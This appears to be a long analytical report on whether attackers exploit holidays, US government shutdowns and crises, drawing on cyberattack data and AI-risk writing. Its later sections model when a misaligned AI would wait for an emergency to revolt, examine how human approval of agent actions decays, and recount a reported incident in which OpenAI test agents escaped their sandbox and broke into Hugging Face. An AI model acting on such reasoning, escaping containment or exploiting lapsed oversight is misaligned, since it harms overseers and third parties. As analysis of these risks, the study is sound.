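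Criminals also have a reason to wait for the night but not for the weekend. In Sophos's cases, the median time from the start of an attack to its detection was three days. If intruders lose their access at a constant rate and half have lost it after three days, an intruder has an 89% chance of keeping it through a twelve-hour wait for nightfall, but only a 31% chance through a five-day wait for Saturday. The real odds are better, because some attacks ended when the criminals chose to strike rather than when they lost access, but waiting for the weekend is still much riskier. Few of these intruders could have waited for Christmas, though the thieves at Bangladesh Bank could have, because they had stayed hidden for months.

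### Staffing and cost

Companies leave fewer people on duty at weekends and holidays. Most large ones have a security operations centre, a team that watches the network for intruders. Of the respondents with such a centre, 78% told Semperis that they cut its staff by half or more at those times, and 6% left it unstaffed. The most common reason was to give employees time off, and 29% said they had not expected an attack. Cybereason, another security company, surveyed 1,203 professionals in 2022 and found that only 7% of companies kept at least 80% of their usual staff at those times.

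There is less evidence on how this affects the response. Cybereason reports that attacks on holidays and weekends took longer to assess and resolve, and that a third of respondents said their organisation had lost more money from one than from a weekday attack. The direction of these differences is plausible, but the findings rely on respondents' memories, and an attack that ruined a holiday is easy to remember. The company's previous survey, Cybereason (2021), questioned only people whose organisations had been hit on a holiday or weekend, so it had no weekday attacks for comparison.

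The people who do respond may be impaired. In retail, 73% of respondents told Cybereason that they had been intoxicated while dealing with a weekend or holiday attack, as did 80% in transport.

### What defenders changed

After an attack, about two-thirds of the retail and transport companies in Cybereason's survey bought new technology, but only about 40% put more staff on duty outside working hours. A quarter still had no specific plan for weekends and holidays.

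The effect of the August 2021 warning is hard to assess. No attack on the scale of Kaseya followed on Labor Day weekend, but that may be because the gang behind the JBS and Kaseya attacks had gone offline in July. Howard University in Washington was hit by ransomware that weekend. Its staff noticed unusual activity on the Friday and shut down the network, and the university cancelled Tuesday's classes. The staff may have been watching more closely because of the warning, or they may have caught the attack anyway because Friday was a working day.

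Round-the-clock monitoring looks more promising. The median time to detection was two days for customers who paid Sophos to watch their networks continuously and five days for companies that called it in after something had gone wrong. Part of that gap exists because the companies that called later had usually missed the early signs. Companies that pay for monitoring may also be more careful in other ways. A fairer test would compare the same companies before and after they began monitoring at night, and count the attacks they stopped as well as those that succeeded.

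## Government transitions, shutdowns and furloughs, 2000 to 2026

Attackers know the date of a US presidential transition years ahead, as they do with a holiday, and the transition can leave senior security posts empty for months. A shutdown comes with less warning. When Congress does not renew an agency's funding in time, work that isn't urgent has to stop and many staff go on unpaid leave, called furlough. In February 2026, the United States went to war with Iran just after a shutdown had furloughed more than 60% of the staff of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

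### Empty posts in 2001

The official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, as quoted by Voices Center, found that a 36-day dispute over the 2000 election had "cut in half the normal transition period". President George W. Bush's deputy cabinet officers were not in place until the spring of 2001, and important officials below them were not in place until the summer or later. On the day of the attacks, only 57% of 123 top posts at the departments of Defense, Justice and State were filled, according to Tippett's *What the 9/11 Commission Found*.

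The Senate caused only a small part of the delay. It confirmed most of the top national security officials within 30 days of their nomination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, but choosing and vetting them had taken about two months after the inauguration. The 9/11 Commission recommended that presidential candidates submit names for security clearance before the election.

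The plotters do not seem to have chosen the date because of the vacancies. Osama bin Laden first wanted the attacks in May or June 2001 but agreed to wait because the hijackers were not ready, according to The Independent's *Bin Laden's plan was to strike before September 11*. The 9/11 Commission reports that by July he wanted them as soon as possible because he was worried about having so many operatives in the United States. Mohamed Atta, the lead hijacker, said he needed another five or six weeks to set a date. In August he suggested waiting until Congress returned in early September.

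An attack in May would have come when the government had even more empty posts, so the delay reduced whatever advantage the transition gave the plotters. It also nearly exposed them when immigration officers arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a possible substitute pilot, on 16 August after his flight instructor reported him.

### Do attackers wait for a change of government?

ASIS International's *DHS Seeks Seamless Transition* (2008) argued that terrorists see transitions as an opportunity. Its examples include the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, within six weeks of a new president taking office; the 2001 attacks, within nine months of the next president taking office; and the failed 2007 attacks in London and Glasgow, within three days of Gordon Brown becoming prime minister.

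A list like this proves little without a base rate. The period from an American election to nine months after the inauguration covers about 11.5 of every 48 months, so about a quarter of attacks timed at random would fall within it. The list also omits the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995 and the bombings of two American embassies in Africa in August 1998, which were not close to a change of president. One attack it does include, the Madrid train bombings three days before Spain's 2004 election, may have been meant to influence voters rather than to exploit distraction.

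The Congressional Research Service's *2012-2013 Presidential Election Period* (2012) also says that some enemies deliberately time their attacks for transitions. But it adds that the timing may depend only on when a group becomes able to attack.

There is better evidence for disputes between states. Binghamton University's *Turnover test* describes a study by Cathy Wu, Amanda Licht and Scott Wolford of disputes between rival countries from 1918 to 2007. Disputes were more likely to escalate under a new democratic leader from a different party than the last one, and under a new autocrat with close ties to the previous regime. The researchers' explanation is that rivals want to find out how tough the new leader is. Such a test works only if the leader notices it, so this is nearly the opposite of exploiting distraction.

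A statistical study described in the Center for Public Integrity's *Debunked terrorist attacks often occur in clusters* found that terrorists in the United States and Europe had generally not chosen symbolic dates for their attacks. The study did not test government transitions, but it suggests that terrorists pay less attention to the calendar than officials expect.

### What stops in a shutdown

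American law forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not approved, except on work that protects life or property. During a shutdown, staff who do this "excepted" work stay on without pay. Their agency can recall furloughed colleagues for a specific emergency, such as a ransomware attack on a critical industry, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Navigates DHS Shutdown With Reduced Staff* (2026).

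CISA's acting director told Congress in February 2026 that during a DHS shutdown the agency would keep its operations centre open day and night, respond to imminent threats and share urgent information about software flaws (Gottumukkala, 2026, *Oversight Hearing*). It would stop strategic planning and writing new security advice, and delay assessments, training and exercises. He also said that CISA could not search for weaknesses before anyone exploited them, according to Defense One's *CISA to furlough most of its workforce under impending DHS shutdown* (2026).

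The law therefore protects the response to an attack better than the work that might have prevented it. The exception requires a tie to an imminent threat, and Gottumukkala pointed out that this is hard to show for prevention. For example, staff could still add an urgent new flaw to CISA's public list of flaws that hackers are exploiting, though probably more slowly. But SecurityWeek expected that they could not follow up with federal agencies that had failed to fix the flaws already listed.

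Much of the harm appears only later. Suppose that CISA would have assessed 80 water plants in eight weeks and found a serious weakness at 20 of them. If new visits take a year to arrange, those weaknesses may remain long after staff return, and an attack through one of them will not look like a result of the shutdown.

Departures during a shutdown also leave the workforce short after it ends, because a replacement needs four to six months of training. McNeill (2026) told Congress in *Funding Lapse and Security Gaps* that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, lost about 1,110 officers during the 43-day shutdown of autumn 2025, 25% more than in the same period of 2024. About 890 would probably have left anyway, so the shutdown accounts for some 220 of the departures. During the 2026 shutdown, the share of officers missing work rose from 4% to 11%,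 and passengers at some airports waited more than four and a half hours. McNeill gave no figures on whether officers missed more weapons, and long queues do not show that they did.

### Attacks during earlier shutdowns

In October 2013 hackers crashed computer systems at the Federal Election Commission, which had furloughed all 339 of its employees. A press investigation that December blamed Chinese hackers. The furlough had left almost no one to watch the systems, but the investigation did not establish that the hackers chose the date for that reason.

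By mid-January 2019, during the 35-day shutdown that had begun in December, more than 80 security certificates on government websites had expired because nobody had renewed them, which made some of the sites unreachable. CISA was still able to issue its first emergency directive on 22 January, ordering agencies to protect themselves against hackers who were redirecting internet traffic. The security company FireEye had tentatively linked that hacking campaign to Iran and traced it back to 2017, so the shutdown cannot explain why it began.

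During the 2025 shutdown, about 65% of CISA's staff were on furlough, according to Lee (2026) in *DHS shutdown fuels cybersecurity concerns as Iran-linked cyberattacks continue across US*. The administration was also permanently laying off some of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Shutdown Layoffs Hit Homeland’s Cybersecurity Agency* (2025). CISA still issued an emergency directive on 15 October after a break-in at F5, a company whose equipment many agencies use. F5 had discovered the intruders in August, well before the shutdown.

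News reports that autumn repeated a claim by the Media Trust, a company that sells protection against malicious online advertising, that cyberattacks on the US government had risen by 85%. The company compared a projection of more than 555 million attacks in October with a figure for September. Even if the projection was accurate, one month's change is weak evidence of a shutdown's effect without figures from other years. The number is also so large that the company seems to have defined an attack very broadly. CISA blocked 2.62 billion malicious connections to federal civilian networks in all of 2025, Lee reports, or about 218 million a month. Most such attempts are automatic and do no harm.

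### Firms whose regulator is closed

Companies know when their regulator shuts down. During the 2018–2019 shutdown, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) furloughed most of its staff, including pollution inspectors. Ruohao Zhang and colleagues used satellite data to measure fine particles in the air near coal-fired power stations. They found that particle pollution rose compared with earlier years, but emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not. Instruments in the chimneys record those gases continuously, so inspectors could have found any excess afterwards, but few power stations had such a record for particles.

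This difference makes coincidence unlikely, because all three pollutants should have risen if the stations had simply burned more coal in a cold month. Some operators apparently saved money on filters when nobody could catch them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission kept fewer than a tenth of its staff working during the same shutdown, but insider trades, like the gases, leave records that investigators can examine when they return. Nguyen and Quoc Nguyen found more insider trading after the commission permanently closed regional offices. A five-week shutdown should tempt fewer executives than a permanent closure, since the investigators will soon be back.

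### CISA during the war with Iran

CISA was already much smaller before the 2026 shutdown. Its staff fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 at the latest count, according to MeriTalk's *CISA loses workers as DHS shutdown drags on, acting director says*. When funding for its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), lapsed on 14 February, CISA planned to keep 888 of 2,341 staff (38%) at work. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Around that time, DHS replaced Gottumukkala with Nick Andersen, according to FEDagent's *Iran Conflict Raises Cybersecurity Concerns as DHS Shutdown, CISA Turmoil Continue*.

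S&P Global (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike saw a surge in activity by pro-Iranian Russian hackers from 28 February to 2 March. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had done little online by then. One Russian-linked group said it had broken into American industrial systems, but CrowdStrike had been unable to confirm this.

On 11 March, hackers wiped data from thousands of devices at Stryker, a medical technology company in Michigan, and disrupted its manufacturing, ordering and shipping, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The pro-Iranian group Handala claimed responsibility. Bloomberg Government's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) described the attack as potentially the first major cyber disruption of an American organisation since the war began. It reduced Stryker's first-quarter earnings, but by 10 April the company had restored its systems and expected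 no material effect on its full-year forecast, according to Whooley's *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (2026). Later in March, hackers linked to Iran said they had broken into FBI director Kash Patel's personal email.

The attacks closest to CISA's work were on industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and other machinery. On 7 April CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that a group linked to Iran had been disrupting these controllers since at least March in the water and energy industries and in local government. Some victims lost money, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

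Andersen, CISA's acting chief, told Congress on 25 March that the shutdown might have reduced the agency's ability to respond to new incidents. It had also led to the cancellation of seven public meetings on a rule that would make companies report cyberattacks. The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations* reports him saying that risks were "accumulating across the system" and that six members of a team that hunts for intruders had resigned in a single day. An official asking for money has a reason to stress the damage, but the resignations and cancelled meetings are specific enough to check.

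On 10 April DHS called all its furloughed staff back to work and paid them from what it called "available funds". CBS News' *DHS orders thousands of furloughed employees back to work despite ongoing shutdown* reported that this raised legal questions, since Congress had still not approved a budget. Even after the recall, the law barred much of CISA's usual outreach to companies and local governments, Andersen said on 16 April, according to MeriTalk. Asked about countering Iranian hackers, he said CISA's capacity was "more limited than I would like".

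The shutdown ended on 30 April after 76 days, a record for a federal department, according to CBS News' *Trump signs bill funding DHS, ending record-breaking 76-day shutdown*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the new homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, then said 1,100 people had left CISA. That would be nearly half the agency if they had all left during the shutdown, so he was probably counting departures since early 2025.

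CISA lost more working time to the earlier cuts than to the furlough. The furlough kept about 1,450 people at home for a little over eight weeks, or roughly 230 years of work. Having 900 fewer staff loses the agency 900 years of work every year. Mullin wanted to recruit about 600 people over a year or more, but the administration's budget proposal would cut nearly 900 more posts, according to MeriTalk. An attacker who wanted to exploit a weaker CISA therefore did not need to strike before the shutdown ended.

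### Did the attacks follow the shutdown or the war?

Nearly all the evidence on motive suggests the hackers were responding to the war. The surge CrowdStrike reported began on the day of the first air strikes, two weeks into the shutdown. Handala said it attacked Stryker in retaliation for strikes that had killed Iranian schoolchildren. The FBI and its partners judged that Iranian campaigns had escalated "likely in response to hostilities". Iran did not choose when the war began, and hackers who wanted to retaliate in March would have done so whether or not CISA was fully staffed.

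Iranian hackers had done much the same in November 2023, when there was no shutdown and CISA was fully funded. A month after the Gaza war began, a group linked to the Revolutionary Guard started a campaign that compromised at least 75 industrial control devices in the United States.

The timing of the attackers' preparations also does not match the shutdown well. The FBI's advisory, updated in July, lists 21 internet addresses the group used and the months it used them. Nine were in use by January 2026, before the shutdown. Four first appear in February, one in March and seven between May and July, after CISA's funding was restored. The July update is naturally weighted towards recent addresses, and use of an address does not show that an attack succeeded. Still, hackers who depended on the furlough should have become less active when it ended.

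The shutdown may nevertheless have helped some attacks succeed. It probably made no difference to the attacks on Patel's personal email account or on Stryker, a private company that has to watch its own network. It may have mattered more for the industrial controllers, because their owners had left them reachable from the internet, a mistake that CISA's suspended searches and assessments are meant to find. Nobody has published a count of the victims CISA would otherwise have warned in time.

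Meanwhile the war put utilities on guard. The American Public Power Association told S&P Global that its members had been on high alert since the bombing began. The American Gas Association found it "challenging" to work with CISA, but it had started replacing government services in 2025, when staff cuts made it doubt their reliability. In early March the EPA, which still had its funding, urged water systems to strengthen their defences, and in April it asked them, in its *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), to check for signs of the Iranian group. Many potential targets therefore became more vigilant even as CISA became less so. CISA's absence would have hurt small water companies with no security staff the most, since they would also have benefited least from the heightened alert.

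### Shields Up in 2022

Four years earlier, CISA had its full staff when it prepared for an expected attack. In February 2022, as Russian troops gathered around Ukraine, it began its Shields Up campaign. It said it knew of no specific, credible threat to the United States but urged every organisation to fix known flaws, test its backups and make sure someone could respond at any hour. It also asked companies to lower their threshold for reporting suspicious activity.

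Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. About an hour earlier, its hackers had disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's army used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of wind turbines in Germany. No comparable attack hit the United States.

The quiet year is weak evidence that Shields Up worked. Russia's hackers were busy in Ukraine, and Russia had good reason to avoid provoking the United States into joining the war. Russia also had not carried out a large destructive attack aimed at American infrastructure in the eight years after it seized Crimea, when there was no campaign like Shields Up. The costliest Russian attack of that period, in 2017, was aimed at Ukraine and spread to American companies by accident. As with Taiwan during the Iran war, a quiet year was likely whether or not the explanation is right.

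In April 2022 American agencies disclosed a set of hacking tools for disrupting industrial controllers before anyone was known to have used them. This was a success for vigilance, but government and private researchers found the tools, and they might have done so without the public Shields Up campaign. A fair test of the campaign would compare how quickly organisations fixed known flaws before and after February 2022, and check whether those that followed the advice suffered fewer break-ins.

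Shields Up consisted largely of outreach, the work that the 2026 shutdown restricted most. DHS officials still telephoned trade groups in March 2026 to advise them to stay vigilant, but CISA was less able to help individual organisations act on this general warning. The Iranian campaign of November 2023 suggests that such help matters. It succeeded against internet-exposed controllers 21 months after CISA had begun urging their owners, through Shields Up, to secure their systems.

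## The argument that a misaligned AI would wait for a crisis, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, predicted that if misaligned AI systems, meaning those with unintended aims, ever caused an irrecoverable catastrophe, it would probably happen during a war, natural disaster, serious cyberattack or other period of "heightened vulnerability". This is an early and influential version of the idea that an AI would wait for a crisis, but it relies little on defenders being distracted.

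### Dependence and cascading failure

Christiano imagined a world in which AI systems do much of the work of companies, courts and armies, and few people understand them in detail. Developers keep the systems that score well in training. A system that seeks influence would score well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Training might therefore produce such systems, and testing might not expose them. They would behave well as long as people could correct any that misbehaved.

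If a war or disaster strikes once society depends on AI too heavily to recover from many systems failing together, a few systems face conditions unlike those of their training and malfunction. Their failures disrupt other systems, and frightened people make mistakes that spread the disruption. Influence-seeking systems now gain more by seizing control of what remains than by continuing to serve, so the later failures, unlike the first, involve a choice. The crisis matters more because people are too weak to recover than because nobody is watching. Assad's allies were similarly too weak to rescue him in 2024.

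Christiano expected a crisis partly because recovery would first become impossible during one. Suppose that dependence on AI rises by 5 points a year and that recovery becomes impossible at 100 points, or at 80 during a serious crisis. Dependence takes four years to rise from 80 to 100, and any serious crisis in those years would make recovery impossible. The chance of at least one is 98% if such crises come once a year on average, and 33% if they come once a decade.

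Faster progress leaves less time for a crisis to occur. If dependence rises from 80 to 100 in four months, the chance of a crisis in that time is only 28%, even if crises happen once a year on average. Christiano allowed for this, expecting very rapid progress to lead to something closer to the familiar story in which one powerful system takes its makers by surprise. In the example, dependence eventually reaches 100 even without a crisis, so a calm world only postpones the danger. Christiano similarly warned a reader against treating unity and stability as "a solution rather than a stopgap".

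Christiano (2023) described reduced vigilance more clearly in a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He said a hot war would make it harder for people to detect and respond to problems, and would give cover for strange behaviour. A war might also change what AI systems expect of each other. While people are in control, each system behaves because the others would help stop it, but that deterrent disappears if each expects the others to revolt. He considered such outcomes fairly plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent.

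The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of riots shows how a crisis might set off a revolt in one group of AI systems but not in an almost identical group. Suppose that nine systems behave in normal times but would each join a revolt once enough others had. The first needs to see one other system revolt, the second needs to see two, and so on up to nine. If a war makes a tenth system malfunction, the first joins it, then the second, and eventually all ten have revolted. But if the first system needs to see two others instead of one, no system joins the one that malfunctioned.

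### Would the systems act together?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to the 2019 scenario. He argued that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. He added that all the world's leaders could launch coups at the same moment, but that does not make it likely.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, replied that influential systems might still prefer a catastrophe if they expected people to take their influence back. He also doubted that they would need much coordination, since many military commanders in China's warlord era had seized power for themselves without a common plan. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult among systems as powerful as companies are now, but fairly easy among systems as powerful as countries.

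The warlords are a good example of a revolt without a plan, but each had his own soldiers and territory, which an AI system that schedules deliveries lacks. Another critic complained that the scenario does not explain what the failing systems do, or whether AI would have to control armies or infrastructure before people lost the ability to recover. Without those details, it is hard to say which emergencies would be serious enough. Some philosophers also doubt the argument's earlier claim that AI systems with many different aims would seek power at all.

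In July 2026 the computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a reason to doubt this argument in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He argued that when current models fail at a task, the failure is usually related to the task. For example, a model may solve a narrow version of the problem or break a common-sense rule to finish the task. He argued that models do not generally pretend to work on one thing while pursuing an unrelated long-term aim, as waiting for a crisis would require. Barak accepted that this could change as models improve, and that a model already skilled at hiding such an aim would be hard to catch.

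### Vulnerability without an emergency

Later writers have focused on the vulnerability and given less weight to the outside crisis. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes "global vulnerability conditions", in which people keep their power only because AI systems choose not to take it or because people succeed in restricting what the systems can do. Such conditions could last through years of peace, and Carlsmith thinks AI development is on course to create them.

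He also distinguishes AI systems that coordinate from systems that go rogue independently. Independent revolts are dangerous only if they happen close together, since otherwise people have time to deal with one before the next begins. Whether or not it distracted people, a crisis could give separate systems the same moment to act, even if they had never communicated.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use the term "state of vulnerability" for a similar situation, in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off. They compare it to a bomb that needs only a spark. The trigger they describe is a malfunction in the AI itself, either misalignment or an ordinary software fault, rather than a war or a flood.

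Stix and colleagues argue that a malfunction is almost certain eventually, because every deployment is "a roll of the dice". If each of 1,000 deployments carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. This holds only if the risk does not fall quickly. If it starts at 1% and halves with each deployment, the total risk stays below 2%, however many deployments follow.

Safety engineers have their own reason to focus less on the trigger. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that weaknesses build up in a control system until some event exposes several of them at once. Investigators who focus on that event may miss why the controls had decayed. The paper recommends regular audits, which resemble the preventive work that CISA had to suspend during the 2026 shutdown. An emergency that stops audits could therefore weaken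 controls long before anything fails.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) connects AI more directly with other dangers, including nuclear weapons, biological attacks and cyber operations. It treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence, and warns that AI may increase all three. If an emergency raised each by half, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). But an emergency can also lower one of these factors, as when curfews restricted the movement of Islamic State's fighters. The report does not predict that a misaligned AI would wait for an emergency.

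### When waiting would pay

In the earlier waiting model, an attack was worth 0.2 in normal times and 0.6 in a distracting emergency, and the attacker lost its chance at a rate of h a year. For an AI system, h is probably high because developers often retrain or replace their models within months. If they do so twice a year on average and such an emergency comes once a year, waiting is worth 0.2, the same as acting at once. If one comes only every ten years, waiting is worth about 0.03.

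An AI that knows its retirement date can wait for an emergency and still act on the last day if none has come. Suppose it will run for exactly six more months and nothing else threatens its chance to act. With one emergency a year on average, it has a 39% chance of seeing one in time, and the whole strategy is worth about 0.36. An unannounced replacement would remove this advantage. Replacement may also matter less than it seems because, as Carlsmith points out, successive generations of AI may have similar flaws. If the next model shares the same aim, it will still have the opportunity to act.

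The model also left out what an AI gains by behaving. Carlsmith compares an AI's best rogue option with its best alternative. Suppose doing its job is worth 0.3 to the AI, while a revolt is worth 0.2 in normal times and 0.6 in an emergency. The AI would behave in normal times and revolt in an emergency. It would do so without having or remembering a plan to wait, because it responds differently when circumstances change, which is close to what Christiano described. If people could raise the value of behaving to 0.7, it would not revolt in either case.

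The AI needs some patience, since power takes time to acquire and use. Carlsmith notes that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might have no time to benefit from stolen computing power. He thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking, but tasks such as helping a company grow over five years are not. Training could also produce patience by accident. In his 2023 talk, Christiano suggested that a model penalised for small misdeeds might learn either to behave well or to avoid only the misdeeds that people can detect and correct. He did not know which was more likely.

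An AI that can search the web would learn of a crisis within minutes. But Windows on Theory points out that a model in a classified facility may get very little news. A model also cannot be sure that an apparent crisis is not a test. If a share t of the crises it sees are tests in which a revolt is certain to fail, acting in one is worth

0.6(1 − t) − t.

This falls to zero when t is 0.375, so if developers staged more than three of every eight crises a model encountered, the model would do better to behave even in a real crisis.

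The emergency may also damage things the AI needs, such as power stations and chip factories. Carlsmith mentions that taking over a damaged world would be less attractive. If an emergency cuts the value of success from 1 to 0.5 and the chance of being stopped to 0.2, acting is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, no more than in normal times. Operators may also disconnect AI agents or freeze software changes when an alert begins, which makes a revolt harder. Waiting therefore makes most sense for an emergency that occupies people without destroying infrastructure or making them suspicious of AI. Many of the wars, disasters and cyberattacks on Christiano's list would not meet those conditions.

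### More authority, fewer checks

An emergency could also make people give AI systems more power. Stix and colleagues expect this to happen gradually anyway, because permissions make an AI more useful and competitors will grant them. In an emergency, a hospital or an army that needed quick decisions might drop its checks on an AI, much as relief agencies relaxed their identity checks after Hurricane Katrina.

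In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI also gains power through an emergency, but it creates the emergency itself. As Boaz Barak summarises the story on the blog Windows on Theory, the AI releases a virus, and people desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to physical resources. Barak finds this less realistic than a gradual loss of control over many generations of AI, because it relies on a sudden jump in ability. In a more ordinary version, people expand an AI's permissions during an emergency for their own reasons and never revoke them, without any hostile act by the AI.

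Panic could have the opposite effect. In one of Barak's scenarios, the US government restricts all new models after terrorists use AI in an attack. The public loses access, but AI companies and security agencies keep using the models internally. He thinks failures are more likely to go unnoticed in such closed settings. Both routes are plausible, but these works describe scenarios and don't measure what organisations did with their AI systems in a real emergency.

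### Do people stop checking?

Oversight by the people and automated systems that watch AI and can stop it may also weaken through routine. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reported that users approved 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone do not show carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

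In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout.

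The decline looks like fatigue, although the rarity of dangerous commands may have contributed, as rare targets did in the search experiments of Caruso and colleagues. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects, and Anthropic was using the results to promote its automated check. Still, 17% is a low refusal rate even for people who had just started.

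Adding human approval to the automated check would hardly have helped. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that the check was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

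According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the program not to ask again about commands. An engineer who does this to save time during an emergency may forget to undo it afterwards. Anthropic's figures do not show when or why people changed the setting.

Experience also changes how people supervise. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving every step to watching for trouble, which may be a sensible use of limited attention as long as somebody is watching.

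Automated checks work as well on a holiday as on a normal workday. A check that can block a dangerous action by itself protects the system even when all the staff are away, but one that only sends a warning needs someone to act on it, and fewer people are on duty during a holiday. Even Anthropic's check returns to manual approval after it has blocked an agent too many times. People then make fewer decisions, which should leave them less tired, but the remaining decisions are the difficult ones.

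Even an AI monitor that runs constantly is useful only if it does not share the aims of the system it watches. Barak thinks developers can rely on AI monitors for now, because today's models do not seem to collude in pursuit of a hidden aim.

### AI teams that check less

AI agents can neglect safety without being tired or hostile. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents that used the same model. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

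Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower when run as a team of agents than as a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task were therefore a poor predictor of how its teams would behave on another.

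The agents in a team tended to keep to their own part of the work. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did. These differences accounted for 84% of the safety gap on that task, but much less of the gap on the news task. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described the same problem among people in 1968. Someone who witnesses an emergency is less likely to help if others are present, because each can leave it to somebody else.

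Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to give the team a written safety specification. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Anthropic's models, their agents were building software, not guarding against a hostile system, and the lapses occurred without an emergency. But an organisation that hurriedly adds AI agents during an emergency could easily forget to put any of them in charge of safety.

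## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Unlike Christiano's and Barak's scenarios, the incident involved real agents and left a dated record of what the people in charge noticed and did while the agents were misbehaving. None of the published reports describes an emergency that distracted either company. But all three alerts that OpenAI describes came at weekends, and the agents carried out most of their attack on Hugging Face on a Saturday and a Sunday.

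OpenAI published the fullest account, a technical report, on 26 August. On the same day, METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It examines the records of about 1,300 agents, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Hugging Face had published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before either company knew whose agents were responsible.

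### The calendar

Both August reports give times in UTC, which in summer is seven hours ahead of San Francisco, where OpenAI is headquartered. The intrusion's end time comes from Hugging Face's log, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Event | UTC | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first alert | Saturday 27 June | hour not published |
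| A shared internal service fails | late on Saturday 4 July | Saturday 4 July |
| OpenAI opens a security incident | Sunday 5 July, 19:50 | Sunday, 12:50 |
| A rebuilt service starts | Monday 6 July, 01:16 | Sunday, 18:16 |
| First agents in METR's main records start | Tuesday 7 July, about 21:00 | Tuesday, about 14:00 |
| Agents reach the internet again | Wednesday 8 July, 00:06 | Tuesday, 17:06 |
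| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's servers | Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | Friday, 21:38 |
| Last recorded action in the intrusion | Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Monday, 07:14 |
| OpenAI's next alert | Sunday 19 July, 12:03 | Sunday, 05:03 |
| OpenAI starts stopping the tests | Sunday 19 July, 17:37 | Sunday, 10:37 |
| OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved | Monday 20 July | hour not published |

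Some of the weekdays depend on the time zone. The intrusion began on a Saturday for Hugging Face's offices in New York and Paris, but on a Friday evening in San Francisco. If OpenAI dated its first alert in UTC and the alert came before 7 a.m. UTC, it was also still Friday in San Francisco then.

### OpenAI saw the alerts but misjudged them

Weekend staffing does not seem to have stopped OpenAI from noticing or answering the first two alerts. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were exchanging messages without permission and probing the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, during the Independence Day weekend, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the failed service. They took it offline that day and had a replacement running about five and a half hours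 after they opened the incident.

OpenAI has not explained the decision of 27 June. One likely reason is that the test asked models to break into software, so staff expected some hostile-looking activity and had trouble telling a real problem from noise, as the defenders of Pearl Harbor did.

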